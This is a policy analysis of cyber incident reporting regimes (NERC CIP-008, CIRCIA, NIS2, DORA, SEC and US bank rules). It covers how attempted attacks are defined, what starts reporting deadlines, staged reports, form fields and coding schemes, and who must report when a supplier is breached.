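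NERC's *DRAFT CIP-008-6 Implementation Guidance* (2019) shows how a utility might decide which attempts to report. In one example, malware on an office computer scans the network for other office machines. The scan also reaches the firewall in front of the control system, but the utility concludes that the malware was not targeting it and does not report the scan. If the malware repeatedly tries to log in to the server that gives remote access to the control system, the utility must report an attempt, even if every login fails. If a login succeeds, the event becomes a full reportable incident. The guidance also suggests that a utility could define an attempt as an act with "malicious intent", which its staff would have to infer from network traffic.

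### What the utilities reported

The new standard took effect on 1 January 2021. Utilities filed two reports that year, eight in 2022 and three in each of the next two years, according to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). All 16 described attempts, and no utility reported that an attacker had got through the perimeter. In 2025 NERC received one report, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

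The three reports from 2024 are modest:

- One utility received 20 alerts about failed logins from addresses in Wyoming and Florida. Both used the same username, so the utility suspected a single attacker.
- Another suffered two waves of password guessing about a month apart. The second locked about 20 staff out of their accounts and strained the IT help desk.
- The third noticed a foreign address scanning its control network for open ports, and its firewall blocked the traffic.

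Probably more than one American utility had its control network scanned from abroad in 2024, but the others decided that the scans were routine. If so, the count reflects how a few utilities wrote their criteria more than how often anyone attacked the grid.

NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) found no material change in the number of reports since the new standard took effect. NERC sent a questionnaire to about 30 utilities and found that most had good detection tools and trained staff. But the standard let utilities use subjective criteria, and most utilities' procedures gave staff some discretion over what to report. The study recommended a minimum definition of an attempt, but not one so broad that utilities would have to report every port scan and phishing email.

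The low count could have causes other than utilities hiding attacks. If the control systems are as well separated as FERC assumed, few attackers may reach them. The standard also leaves out systems that NERC classes as low-impact, so an attack on a small substation may not count. Control Global's *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring The Truth* contrasts the eight reports of 2022 with 35 occasions on which control centres told the Department of Energy that they had completely lost monitoring or control for at least half an hour. A failed server or a bad software update can also cause such a loss, which weakens the comparison.

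NERC has been slow to revise the definition. Its standards committee accepted a request to revise the standard in July 2023, according to *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold*. Nearly two years later, the drafters were still discussing how to establish an attacker's intent. One proposal recorded in NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025) would avoid the need to establish intent by defining an attempt as any action that "circumvents, disables, or renders ineffective" a required security control, whatever its effect on the grid. In September 2025 NERC was recruiting more drafters, and its *Standards Announcement* (2025) did not list the project as high priority.

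NERC had warned FERC about part of this problem and had wanted to collect the information through a standing data request, which it could revise more easily than a formal standard. FERC preferred a standard because it could review the text and audit compliance. But the power to enforce the duty helped little while each utility decided what it had to report.

### Leaving attempts to volunteers

Congress left attempted attacks out of CIRCIA's reporting requirement. A company must report an event only if it actually jeopardizes a system or its information. A company that catches an intruder before any damage may still have to report, because CISA's proposed rule covers persistent access.

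The EU also limits mandatory reporting mostly to actual incidents, but it adds a formal channel for voluntary reports. Article 30 of NIS2 lets organisations notify the authorities of near misses and cyber threats, and Article 19 of DORA lets financial firms notify their supervisors of significant cyber threats. A bank that blocks a new kind of attack on its payment system can therefore warn its supervisor without having to decide whether the attack was "major".

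If reporting attempted attacks is voluntary, an attempt doesn't need a precise definition, because no company breaks the law by failing to report one. But voluntary reporting relies on companies coming forward, which most of the Hive gang's victims did not do. A company that has blocked an attack has even less to gain from reporting it, since it needs no help, though it also has less to be ashamed of.

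### How aviation collects near misses

The best-known system for persuading people to report events that did no harm is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975. A pilot who lines up to land on the wrong runway and pulls away in time has good reason not to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines and can penalise them. The pilot can instead report it to the space agency NASA, which runs the system for the FAA and has no power over airlines.

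NASA removes details that would identify the people involved, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, may not use the report in enforcement action. This limited immunity gives the pilot a personal reason to report. NASA then publishes the hazards found in the reports, so that other crews can learn about a confusing runway, for example, before they make the same mistake. Wei and Heim also credit the system's success to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in its design.

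The system had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, or about 40,000 a year on average. That annual average is more than CISA expected under CIRCIA, even though reporting to the system is voluntary. Wei and Heim add that the reports revealed hazards that no other source had shown. The large number of reports shows that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient, though it does not by itself show that the reports made flying safer.

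The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model and also had NASA run it, but with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme did not work. An independent recipient and confidential handling were evidently not enough. One likely reason is that the rail scheme needed companies to take part, while a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. Cyber near misses look more like the rail case, because the evidence is usually in the company's own logs and an employee who sent it out without permission could get in trouble.

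### Should the channel be voluntary?

One argument for a voluntary, protected channel is that failed attacks and near misses hurt nobody. Wei and Heim find a consensus among researchers that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court, although survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour. A duty to report failed attacks would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator can often discover a power cut that a company failed to report but has little chance of discovering a failed attack.

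The objection to voluntary reporting is that companies choose what to disclose. A company might report a clever phishing campaign that its staff spotted, because that makes its defences look good. It has much less reason to report that an intruder spent eight months on an unpatched server and left without taking anything. Removing the company's name offers limited protection if the details of its systems identify it.

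Evidence from other kinds of reporting supports the objection. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are required to report, file 90% of the reports in a central US database on the safety of medical products. They also describe a study of state data breach laws, some of which exempted stolen data that was encrypted. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that ended the exemption for such cases. A near miss is even easier to conceal than these breaches.

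The case for mandatory reporting is therefore strongest for intrusions that got past a defence but did no damage. Others can learn the most from them, companies have the most reason to hide them, and a regulator can define them without guessing at anyone's intentions. Failed attempts and unexploited weaknesses are better reported voluntarily, and routine probes need not be reported. The definition proposed to NERC's drafters, an action that defeats a required security control, is close to the right test for a mandatory report. It works for the grid because it applies to a short list of protected systems. Applied to a whole company, it would be too broad, because it would cover every phishing email that got past the spam filter.

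## How soon must a report be made, and how complete must it be?

In the first hours of an attack, a company may know that its servers have stopped working but not how the attacker got in or what they took. A report sent then can warn other companies while the attacker is still active, but parts of it will probably be wrong. A report sent a month later will be more accurate, but by then the attacker may have reached most of the companies that a warning could have helped.

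The number of hours a company gets to report means little unless the rule also defines the trigger, the event from which those hours are counted. Debates about this tradeoff tend to focus on the number of hours.

### What starts the clock

The earliest commonly used trigger for a reporting deadline is the company's awareness of an incident. Article 23 of NIS2 requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware (EUR-Lex, 2022). A regulator can check when the company became aware fairly easily, because alerts and staff messages carry timestamps. It is less clear what the company must be aware of. An engineer may notice a failed server at six in the morning and learn only at noon that thousands of customers have lost service. The Luxembourg regulator ILR eases this problem by accepting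 an early warning before the company can define the impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant.

Under CIRCIA, a company has 72 hours to report from when it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. National Law Review notes that the statute does not define the phrase. Mondaq describes it as requiring less certainty than a confirmed conclusion, though the company must investigate enough to have a factual basis. A ransom note on a screen would probably be enough, but one odd login from abroad probably would not.

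Under DORA, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a financial firm to send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. But a firm that classifies the incident after those 24 hours have passed still gets four hours from classification. A bank that classifies an incident 22 hours after becoming aware of it therefore has two hours left to report it, while a bank that takes 25 hours has four.

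US bank regulators use a later trigger. Their joint rule (OCC, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*) requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours after it "determines" that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred. The FDIC's 2020 draft, which has the same title, counted the 36 hours from when the bank believed in good faith that such an incident had occurred. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Banking Regulators Issue 36-Hour Cybersecurity Breach Notification Requirement* (2022), regulators expect banks to take "a reasonable amount of time" over the decision, and the 36 hours do not start until it is made.

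Goodwin's *Thirty-Six Hour Breach Notification Rule Puts Banking Organizations on Notice* (2021) calls this deadline considerably tighter than the 72 hours under the EU's data protection law and New York's financial cybersecurity rules. But the 36 hours start when the bank decides that a reportable incident has occurred, so the bank rule is tighter than a 72-hour limit that runs from awareness only if the bank decides within 36 hours of becoming aware.

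The SEC's reporting period usually starts last. A listed company must publish its filing within four business days of determining that the incident is material, and it must make that determination without unreasonable delay. Because materiality depends on the consequences for investors, a company can fully understand how an attack happened before the four days begin.

None of these deadlines starts to run until someone notices the intruder, so when espionage has gone undetected for eighteen months, reporting within 24 hours rather than 72 makes little difference.

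### One attack under five regimes

Suppose a financial group listed in New York owns an American bank, an EU bank and a European data-centre company, and ransomware hits systems all three share. The example assumes CIRCIA's duties already apply, although the final rule is still under White House review. Fein and colleagues put the usual maximum for such a review at 90 days, so it could last until 30 December.

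- **Wednesday 3 March, 06:00.** Staff at the data-centre company find a ransom note and see that its service is down. Both banks learn of the attack at once.
- **Wednesday, 10:00.** Investigators find that criminals have encrypted the American bank's core systems. The bank now reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred.
- **Wednesday, 14:00.** The EU bank classifies the incident as major.
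- **Wednesday, 20:00.** The American bank determines that the incident is serious enough to notify its regulator.
- **Thursday, 18:00.** The American bank pays the ransom.
- **Monday 8 March.** The parent company finds the attack material.

If every company waits until the last permitted moment, and the EU bank's services are back by Friday evening, the reports fall due as follows:

| Due | Report | What started the clock | Time since discovery |
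|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 3 March, 18:00 | DORA first notice | Classification, Wed 14:00 | 12 hours |
| Thu 4 March, 06:00 | NIS2 early warning | Awareness, Wed 06:00 | 24 hours |
| Fri 5 March, 08:00 | US bank notice | Determination, Wed 20:00 | 50 hours |
| Fri 5 March, 18:00 | CIRCIA ransom payment report | Payment, Thu 18:00 | 60 hours |
| Sat 6 March, 06:00 | NIS2 incident notification | Awareness, Wed 06:00 | 72 hours |
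| Sat 6 March, 10:00 | CIRCIA incident report | Reasonable belief, Wed 10:00 | 76 hours |
| Sat 6 March, 18:00 | DORA intermediate report | First notice, Wed 18:00 | 84 hours |
| Fri 12 March | SEC filing | Materiality finding, Mon 8 March | 9 days |
| Tue 6 April | NIS2 final report | Incident notification, Sat 6 March | About a month |
| Tue 6 April | DORA final report | Intermediate report, Sat 6 March | About a month |

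The group owes seven reports in the first 84 hours. It can file one fewer by combining the two CIRCIA reports, which the statute allows when a company pays a ransom before the 72-hour deadline for the incident report. To meet the ransom deadline as well, the group would have to submit the combined report by Friday evening, 16 hours before the incident report would otherwise be due.

Small changes in the triggers would shift the deadlines in the table. If the American bank's managers had taken three days to reach their determination, the 36-hour notice would have been due on Sunday at 18:00, more than a day after CIRCIA's 72-hour report. Under the 2020 draft, a good-faith belief formed at 10:00 on Wednesday would have brought the same notice forward to Thursday at 22:00. If the parent company had decided on the first day that the attack was material, its public filing would have been due on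 Tuesday 9 March instead of Friday.

European supervisors also changed the starting point of one deadline after industry complained about the time limits. In the draft that Better Regulation's *Time limits for the initial notification and intermediate report and final reports* (2023) reproduces, DORA's intermediate report was due 72 hours after classification. In the final version, the 72 hours run from the first notice. A Council of the EU document describes this as an extension of up to 24 hours, but a bank that sends its first notice within four hours of classification gains four hours at most.

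The supervisors also let small financial firms whose deadline falls on a weekend wait until noon on the next working day. Banks cannot do this for their first two reports, so the EU bank in the example has to file on Saturday evening.

### How much a faster report is worth

A simple model shows when speed matters. Suppose that an attacker takes *k* new victims a day in a campaign lasting *T* days. The first victim reports on day *t*, and the agency needs another *L* days to turn the report into a warning. If the warning lets a share *p* of the remaining victims protect themselves, the number of attacks it prevents is

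*p* × *k* × (*T* − *t* − *L*),

or zero if the warning comes out after the campaign has ended.

If a campaign hits five new victims a day and a warning would protect 40% of them, each day of warning prevents two attacks. If the campaign lasts two weeks, the first report arrives on day 3, and the agency takes two days to issue a warning, the remaining nine days of warning prevent 18 attacks. Reporting on day 1 instead raises this to 22.

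The agency could achieve the same improvement without a shorter deadline by issuing its warning on the day it receives the report. If the agency takes 13 days or more, the shorter deadline doesn't help, because the warning comes too late whether the victim reports on day 1 or day 3.

A much shorter lag can have the same effect if the agency works in batches. If it sends out warnings every Friday, reports from Monday and Wednesday lead to the same warning. A shorter deadline can even delay warnings. If the deadline is two days shorter, companies may report many incidents that they would have recognised as trivial in that time. If reading the extra reports adds more than two days to the queue, the warning comes out later.

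The risk is real in the United States because CISA lost about a third of its workforce, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). It has since added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects over 400 more, though in September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for security clearance. CIRCIA gives CISA 24 hours to pass a report to other federal agencies, but that deadline does not cover warnings to companies. Congress barred CISA from requiring a company to report an incident sooner than 72 hours after it reasonably believes one has occurred. If warnings come too late, CISA can therefore speed up its own work but cannot make companies report sooner than that.

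The model assumes that victims accumulate at a steady rate, but in real campaigns they often don't. Attackers who discover a flaw in widely used software may break into most of the vulnerable companies within a few days, so even a 24-hour report may come too late for many of them. There is much more time to warn other companies when a spy breaks into one a month. The model also leaves out the help that an agency can give the victim itself, which may be useful even if the agency never issues a warning.

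### When the first figures are wrong

The other side of the tradeoff is accuracy, since a first figure can be far from the truth. Ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, in February 2024. In July the company reported to the US health department that the breach had affected 500 people. It raised the number to about 100 million in October and to about 190 million in January 2025.

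The company entered 500 as a placeholder while it was still counting, because breaches that affect at least 500 people go on the department's public list. Anyone who used the list that August to count the patients whose data had been breached would have missed nearly 190 million of them.

The Change Healthcare report is weak evidence against fast reporting. The company filed the figure of 500 about five months after the attack, so a deadline of a week or a month instead of 72 hours would not have produced a better number. The final reports that NIS2 and DORA require after about a month would also have been due long before the count was complete. An option to answer "unknown" would have helped, since a false number does more harm in a database than a blank. This is also a single extreme case, so it is little help in estimating how often first reports mislead.

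Some facts about an attack take much longer to establish than others. A company may find the address of the attacker's server within hours but need months to go through the stolen files and work out whose names are in them. Other companies can block the server as soon as they know its address, even if the number of people affected is still unknown. A law that requires both facts in the same report either delays the address or forces the company to guess the number.

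### Reporting in stages

Reporting rules usually ask for a short first notice and then for corrections. According to *NIS 2 Directive, Preamble 101-110*, the EU chose several stages to balance speed against detail. Swift reports can stop an incident from spreading and bring the victim help, while detailed reports make it possible to learn from the incident. The early warning should contain only what the authority needs to know about the incident and what the company needs in order to ask for help. Severity, impact and any indicators of compromise can wait for the 72-hour notification, and the root cause can wait for the final report.

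In the warning model, this can work better than a single deadline. Suppose the victim has a 50% chance of identifying how the attacker got in on day 1, and a 90% chance by day 3. A warning that names the wrong method prevents no attacks. With the earlier numbers, a single report prevents 11 attacks on average if made on day 1 and about 16 if made on day 3. If the victim reports on day 1 and corrects any mistake on day 3, the average is about 18.

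The advantage over waiting is only about two attacks, and it depends on companies acting on the correction. A security team that spent a weekend fixing the wrong vulnerability may respond more slowly to the correction. So an agency should probably label uncertain warnings as uncertain, or hold back a doubtful detail until a second victim confirms it.

Other EU laws vary the schedule:

- Operators covered by the EU's directive on critical entities must send a first notice within 24 hours "unless operationally unable to do so", and a detailed report within a month where relevant, according to SpringLex's *Article 15 Incident notification* (2022).
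- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Taylor Wessing lists an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

Under the second schedule, the final report is due after the repair instead of on a fixed date. This is sensible because a manufacturer that needs ten weeks to write a patch does not have to file a "final" report in week four about a problem it has not solved. The weakness is that a slow manufacturer also postpones its own deadline.

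CIRCIA goes further and sets no fixed dates for supplemental reports, though the duty to send them lasts until the company tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. DORA, by contrast, requires an intermediate report even if nothing has changed since the first notice. DORA's approach gives supervisors predictable updates on every incident, while CIRCIA's avoids reports with nothing new in them. But under CIRCIA the company has to judge which new information is substantial enough to report, and an agency that hears nothing for two weeks cannot tell whether the facts are stable or the company has stopped reporting.

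### What staged reporting costs

Each stage takes time from people who are trying to end the attack. If each of the seven early reports in the example needs an engineer, a lawyer and a manager for two hours, the group spends 42 hours of staff time on them in three and a half days. A multinational bank has enough staff to do this. A small hospital would have to file fewer reports, but it might have only two people who understand its network, and neither can restore patient records while explaining the attack to an official.

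Under the NIS2 recitals, governments should ensure that reporting does not divert staff from handling the incident. The recitals include no method for doing this, and a company must still write two reports in three days. CIRCIA is more practical because it lets a law firm, insurer or incident response company file the report for the victim. The victim remains responsible for the report, and the third party still has to get the facts from someone who knows them.

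DORA also lets a firm that cannot meet a deadline report late if it tells its supervisor before the deadline passes and explains the delay. This is probably the right kind of exception for a firm in serious trouble, because the supervisor still learns that something is wrong.

The legal risk is harder to remove. Suppose the EU bank reports on Wednesday evening that the attacker took no customer data, then discovers on Sunday that the attacker took a great deal. Customers' lawyers will ask what the bank had checked before it said so. If the parent company repeats the claim in its public filing, investors who relied on it may sue as well. Under NIS2, the "mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability. That protects the decision to report but does not clearly protect a false statement in the report.

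Companies can respond by writing that they have "no evidence at this time" of stolen data. The phrase can be accurate whether investigators searched the logs and found nothing or nobody has looked yet. An agency deciding whether to warn thousands of other companies needs to know whether anyone has looked.

Some rules allow for mistakes in reports. Under DORA, a financial firm can tell its supervisor that an incident it reported as major was not. CIRCIA requires details only to the extent that they are "applicable and available", and companies must send different information when they find it, so a correction need not look like an admission of wrongdoing. A law could go further and rule out penalties for an honest mistake in a first notice if the company corrects it promptly. It would still need to punish a company that knew the statement was false.

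There is a good case for requiring a very short first notice about a day after a company becomes aware of an incident, followed by updates when the facts change. Awareness is a better trigger than a formal determination because a company can delay making a determination, but it works only if regulators accept notices about incidents that turn out to be minor. The choice between 24 and 72 hours matters less than it seems, unless the agency has staff on duty who can read reports and send warnings over the weekend.

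## What should a report contain, and in what format?

A very short first notice has room for only a few facts, and somebody has to choose them. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should start from the decisions a report is supposed to inform and derive both the fields and the deadline from those. US agencies have mostly written their forms separately. A federal count that Healey quotes found 13 forms and 10 websites, and only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accepted another agency's form.

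### Which facts serve which purpose

The table below sorts the main facts about a typical ransomware attack by who needs them and when the victim is likely to know them. The timings are rough judgements, and the facts would take longer to learn in a quiet espionage case.

| Fact | Who needs it most | At 24 hours | At 72 hours | At one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact person, which systems still work | Officials helping the victim | Known | Known, but changing | Little use |
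| Indicators of compromise | Other likely targets | A few | Most | Often out of date |
| How the attacker got in | Other targets, statisticians | A guess | Often known | Usually confirmed |
| Services and customers affected | Supervisors | Rough idea | Estimate | Mostly known |
| Data stolen | The people it describes | Rarely known | Types of data | Often still incomplete |
| Why the defences failed | Other companies, statisticians | Unknown | Partly known | Usually known |
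| Cost | Supervisors, statisticians | Unknown | Unknown | Estimate |

The first notice should ask for the contact, the state of the systems and any indicators, because the facts most useful for a warning are available early and quickly lose their value. Causes and costs should be left for the final report, since most of the facts needed for statistics become known later and remain useful.

### CISA's form of November 2026

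CISA designed its new form for voluntary reporters, federal agencies and companies that already owe reports under other rules. CISA's draft *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, which may differ in places from the live version, requires every reporter to give a contact and a short summary in their own words, and nearly all to name the victim's sector. Reporters then choose one or more types of incident, rate the harm to public health and safety, and identify the part of the network the intruder reached. Later questions cover the attacker's techniques, indicators of compromise, affected systems, exploited vulnerabilities and stolen information, and naming the attacker is optional.

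Most of the technical questions are compulsory, but a reporter can tick "unknown at this time" or state that there is nothing to report yet. The question on public health and safety instead combines "no impact" and "unknown impact" in its lowest answer, so an analyst cannot tell a hospital that has checked on its patients and found no harm from one that has not had time to check.

The incident types also overlap. CISA gives exploiting a vulnerability as an example of both malware and hacking. Reporters may select both, but two victims of the same attack could easily select different types.

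A security team can describe the attacker's techniques with exact entries from MITRE ATT&CK, while a small clinic can choose only the broad stage of the attack. The reporter then links each indicator to a technique where possible, because a company that receives a suspicious address needs to know whether the address was used to send phishing emails or to receive stolen files.

Estimates of how long a report takes vary widely. The notice on the live form gives 30 minutes, including the time to gather information, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. But CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* estimates three hours for a first report. Testers had needed 45 to 90 minutes for the form alone, already more than the notice's total, and CISA assumed one hour plus two more for collecting the facts. CISA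 has since removed duplicate questions, which may explain part of the gap.

The statement allows 7.5 hours for each update. In its table, CISA multiplies 26,000 first reports by three hours and gets 52,000 hours instead of 78,000. With the correct figure, updates make up about two thirds of the work. CISA also values that work at $44.74 an hour, the average for all US occupations, although lawyers and security engineers cost far more.

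### DORA's fields, stage by stage

The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) has 76 numbered fields. Fifteen identify the firm and its contacts, and the other 61 are divided among the three reports.

- **First notice (10 fields).** The firm gives the times of detection and classification, a description of the incident and the criteria that made it major. It also explains how it discovered the incident, whether the incident began at a supplier or another financial firm, and whether it has activated its continuity plan.
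- **Intermediate report (35 fields).** Nine fields deal with clients, counterparts and transactions. Others cover downtime, lost data, the attacker's techniques and temporary repairs. The last of the 35 is for indicators of compromise.
- **Final report (16 fields).** Five fields concern root causes. The firm also reports how and when it resolved the incident, what it cost and how much money it recovered.

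This order suits a financial supervisor, who first wants to know whether a bank can still serve its clients. It works less well for warning other banks, because the indicators are not due until the intermediate report, up to 72 hours after the first notice. A bank may fill in later fields early, so it could send an attacker's server address on the first day, but it is not required to. Requiring that field in the first notice whenever the bank has the information would add little work.

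The template handles uncertain numbers better than CISA's form does. Firms must estimate where they lack accurate data, so the supervisor still gets a number. Separate fields record whether the figures for clients and downtime are actual or estimated, so the supervisor can judge how far to trust them.

### CIRCIA and the question about defences

Congress specified much of the content of a CIRCIA report in the statute, including the affected systems, the dates, the impact, the attacker's methods and the kinds of information taken. Where applicable, the company must also describe the vulnerabilities the attacker exploited and the defences in place. In 2024, CISA proposed adding the technical details and physical location of affected systems, a copy of any malware the company has, and an account of the company's response. The final rule may change these additions.

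The item on defences is the most sensitive. An accurate answer shows how to attack the company again, which matters if somebody steals the agency's files, and it would also interest a regulator or a customer's lawyer. A company may answer by listing the security products it owns, which reveals little about whether anyone had configured them properly.

CISA wants reports to describe the victim's defences because the attack method alone does not show which ones failed. But data from victims alone can be misleading. If half of the hospitals that report an attack had a second login step, the step might be useless, or it might work well but be in place at nearly every hospital. To find out, CISA would need to know how common the step is among hospitals that had no breach, and incident reports cannot provide that.

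CISA has faced a similar dispute over its voluntary form (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025). One commenter wanted fewer fields and less detail about each affected system. CISA partly agreed. Ransomware victims could group similar machines and would give full details only of those that contributed to the damage. CISA also dropped a question on whether the incident had broken any law or policy.

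Another commenter wanted CISA to ask how well prepared the victim had been. CISA agreed and drafted a scale from "unprepared" to "well prepared", whose lowest level included weak passwords and no firewall. The later draft of the form leaves the question out. Few lawyers would have let a client choose the lowest level, so the answers would probably have made victims look better prepared than they were.

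CISA has said that CIRCIA reports will use their own set of questions, so the changes to the voluntary form do not show what the final rule will require. CISA can narrow the question about defences but cannot drop it, because it is in the statute.

### One attack in three coding schemes

Companies and agencies use several schemes to describe attacks in standard terms. Their differences are easiest to see with an invented incident:

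> On Monday a criminal logs in to a hospital's remote-access server with a contractor's stolen password. The hospital normally requires a second login step, but its IT manager exempted this account because the contractor's old software did not support it. Nobody closed the account when the contract ended in March. On Wednesday the criminal copies patient files to a server at 203.0.113.7 and encrypts the billing database.

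**MITRE ATT&CK**, the catalogue behind CISA's form, groups attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve. An analyst would code the login as External Remote Services (T1133) and Valid Accounts (T1078), and the encryption as Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486). The analyst would code the copying of files as Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) only if the criminal also used the server that received them to control the attack. The same sequence of codes from ten other hospitals would be only weak evidence of a common attacker, because many criminals use stolen passwords and ransomware.

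The telecommunications company Verizon created **VERIS**, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, and uses it for annual statistics on breaches. A VERIS record describes who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. Here, an outside criminal seeking money used stolen credentials and ransomware against servers, and the hospital lost both the confidentiality and the availability of its data. The record also includes the victim's industry and size, which allows comparisons between, for example, hospitals and banks.

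**STIX** (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format that lets security programs exchange threat data. The hospital could publish an indicator with the pattern `ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7'` and link it to a description of the ransomware. Another hospital's firewall could load the indicator and block the address within minutes, without anyone retyping it. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* already allow federal agencies to submit reports in STIX. CISA is also developing automated submission for its new form but has given no date.

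| Detail | ATT&CK | VERIS | STIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal used a stolen password | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a linked technique |
| Address of the criminal's server | No | Not in a basic record | Yes |
| Hospital's industry and size | No | Yes | Industry, if the hospital adds it |
| Billing database became unavailable | Only that the criminal encrypted data | Yes | Only in notes |
| Why the old account still worked | No | Only in notes | Only in notes |

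The schemes serve different purposes and can be used together, since a STIX file can include ATT&CK codes. But none of them has a good place for the advice that would help other hospitals most, which is to look for old accounts once exempted from the second login step. A report can convey that only in a sentence or two of ordinary text.

### Codes or free text?

Codes make counting easy. With 500 coded reports, an analyst can find out in a minute how many attacks began with a stolen password. In its supporting statement, CISA allows one hour of staff time to review each report, so one person would need about three months to review 500 narratives. Codes also help when a reporter writes badly or in another language.

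Category codes work less well for new kinds of attack. An attack that fits no category is filed under "other", where it may sit with many unrelated incidents until somebody reads the descriptions. The victims who choose the codes do so only once or twice in their careers, during an emergency, so they are likely to code inconsistently even when they are honest.

But free text lets companies say very little. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit that tracks breaches, found that nearly every breach notice gave details of the cause in 2020, but seven in ten did not in 2025. Its president, James Lee, told IT Brew that lawyers now advise companies to leave out anything the law does not require, to avoid helping people who might sue (*ITRC breach report reveals lack of detailed breach reporting*, 2026). These notices go to the public, so a company may be more open in a confidential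 report to an agency. The centre wants lawmakers to make companies state the exact cause. A compulsory field would at least make a company that gave no cause write "unknown", and the agency could then ask again a month later.

Nobody can reconstruct a narrative from its codes, which is a reason to ask the victim for a short account and have trained agency staff do most of the coding. A few dozen analysts would also apply the categories more consistently than thousands of victims. Coding the reports would take more of the agency's time, so the victim should still enter simple facts such as dates, addresses and sector directly.

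The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) recommends asking every organisation a limited set of core questions, and further questions that depend on the type of incident. CISA could ask for more technical detail from organisations able to provide it, or when the incident is severe. This seems right, provided the core questions include a free-text question on why the attack succeeded. Organisations should be able to leave that question until the final report.

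### One report for several recipients

A common format could also save a company from describing the same attack several times. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has developed the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of fields that authorities can adopt in full or in part. The EU plan for a single entry point would instead let a company report under several EU laws through one portal. The two would work best together, because the company could then avoid both rewording its answers and submitting them repeatedly.

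In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security has recommended a model form for federal agencies, as SecurityWeek reported. On CISA's new form, a pipeline company or power utility can indicate which other reporting rule it wants to satisfy, and CISA intends to pass the report to the relevant regulator if the two have an agreement. SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues that a complete report to CISA should be enough for the whole federal government, although other agencies could still ask for information they need for their own work.

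But a shared form tends to grow. If five authorities need the same ten facts and each wants ten more of its own, one combined form would have 60 fields, compared with 100 across five separate forms. That helps a company that must report to all five, but a company that reports to only one would face 40 irrelevant questions. CISA deals with this by choosing the questions according to who is reporting, why, and what happened, so no reporter sees the full set.

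## Who must report when a supplier is breached and its customers are harmed?

A company can report only what it knows, and it may know very little about an attack that came through a supplier. A hospital that keeps patient records with a cloud provider may find the records for sale online, but only the provider can see how the thief got them. The law may require a report from the hospital, the provider, both or neither.

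### Who has the evidence

A cloud host runs the machines and keeps the logs, so it can usually work out which customers an intruder reached. But it often doesn't know what those customers store, so it can't tell whether the intruder copied holiday photos or medical records.

A managed service provider runs other firms' IT and holds administrator passwords for many of them. An attacker who takes over the provider can enter each client's systems with the tools the provider's staff use, so the intrusion looks to the client like routine maintenance. The provider has the best chance of noticing intrusions across several clients, but it may lose all its clients if it discloses the breach.

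With software makers, the positions are reversed, because the product often runs on customers' own machines. The customers have the logs, and the maker may learn of an attack only when one of them calls. But the maker knows the code and is usually the only one who can fix it.

### How the laws divide the duty

The table shows who must act if an incident at a supplier is serious enough to meet each law's threshold.

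| Regime | Must the supplier report to an authority? | Must the customer? | Must the supplier tell the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Only if it is itself a covered entity | Yes, if it is a covered entity | No |
| NIS2 | Yes, if it is a cloud or managed service provider in scope | Yes, if it is in scope and the incident is significant for it | Yes, where appropriate |
| DORA | No | Yes, if it is a financial firm | Through the contract |
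| EU data protection law | No, if it only handles data for the customer | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Yes, without undue delay |
| UK bill | Yes, if it is a managed service provider in scope | Yes, if it is in scope | Yes, if the incident is likely to affect the customer |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Yes, if it makes the product | No | Yes |

CIRCIA's proposal treats each organisation separately. Its criterion on supplier compromises would require the customer to report, and a large technology supplier would probably have to report too, because information technology is one of the 16 sectors. But a customer whose supplier doesn't tell it about the breach has no reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so its 72-hour reporting period doesn't start.

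EU data protection law has a similar weakness. A company that decides how to use personal data (the "controller") must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. A supplier that handles the data on its behalf (the "processor") must tell the controller "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. The controller's 72 hours normally start when the processor tells it, so a slow processor delays the report to the authority without making the controller miss its deadline.

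DORA leaves the duty to report with the bank even if its supplier caused the failure. This suits supervisors, since the bank knows better than its cloud host which clients it can still serve, but an outage at one host may lead 60 banks to file separate reports. US bank regulators also make the bank report, but they require its service providers to alert the bank as soon as possible to any incident likely to disrupt the service for four hours or more.

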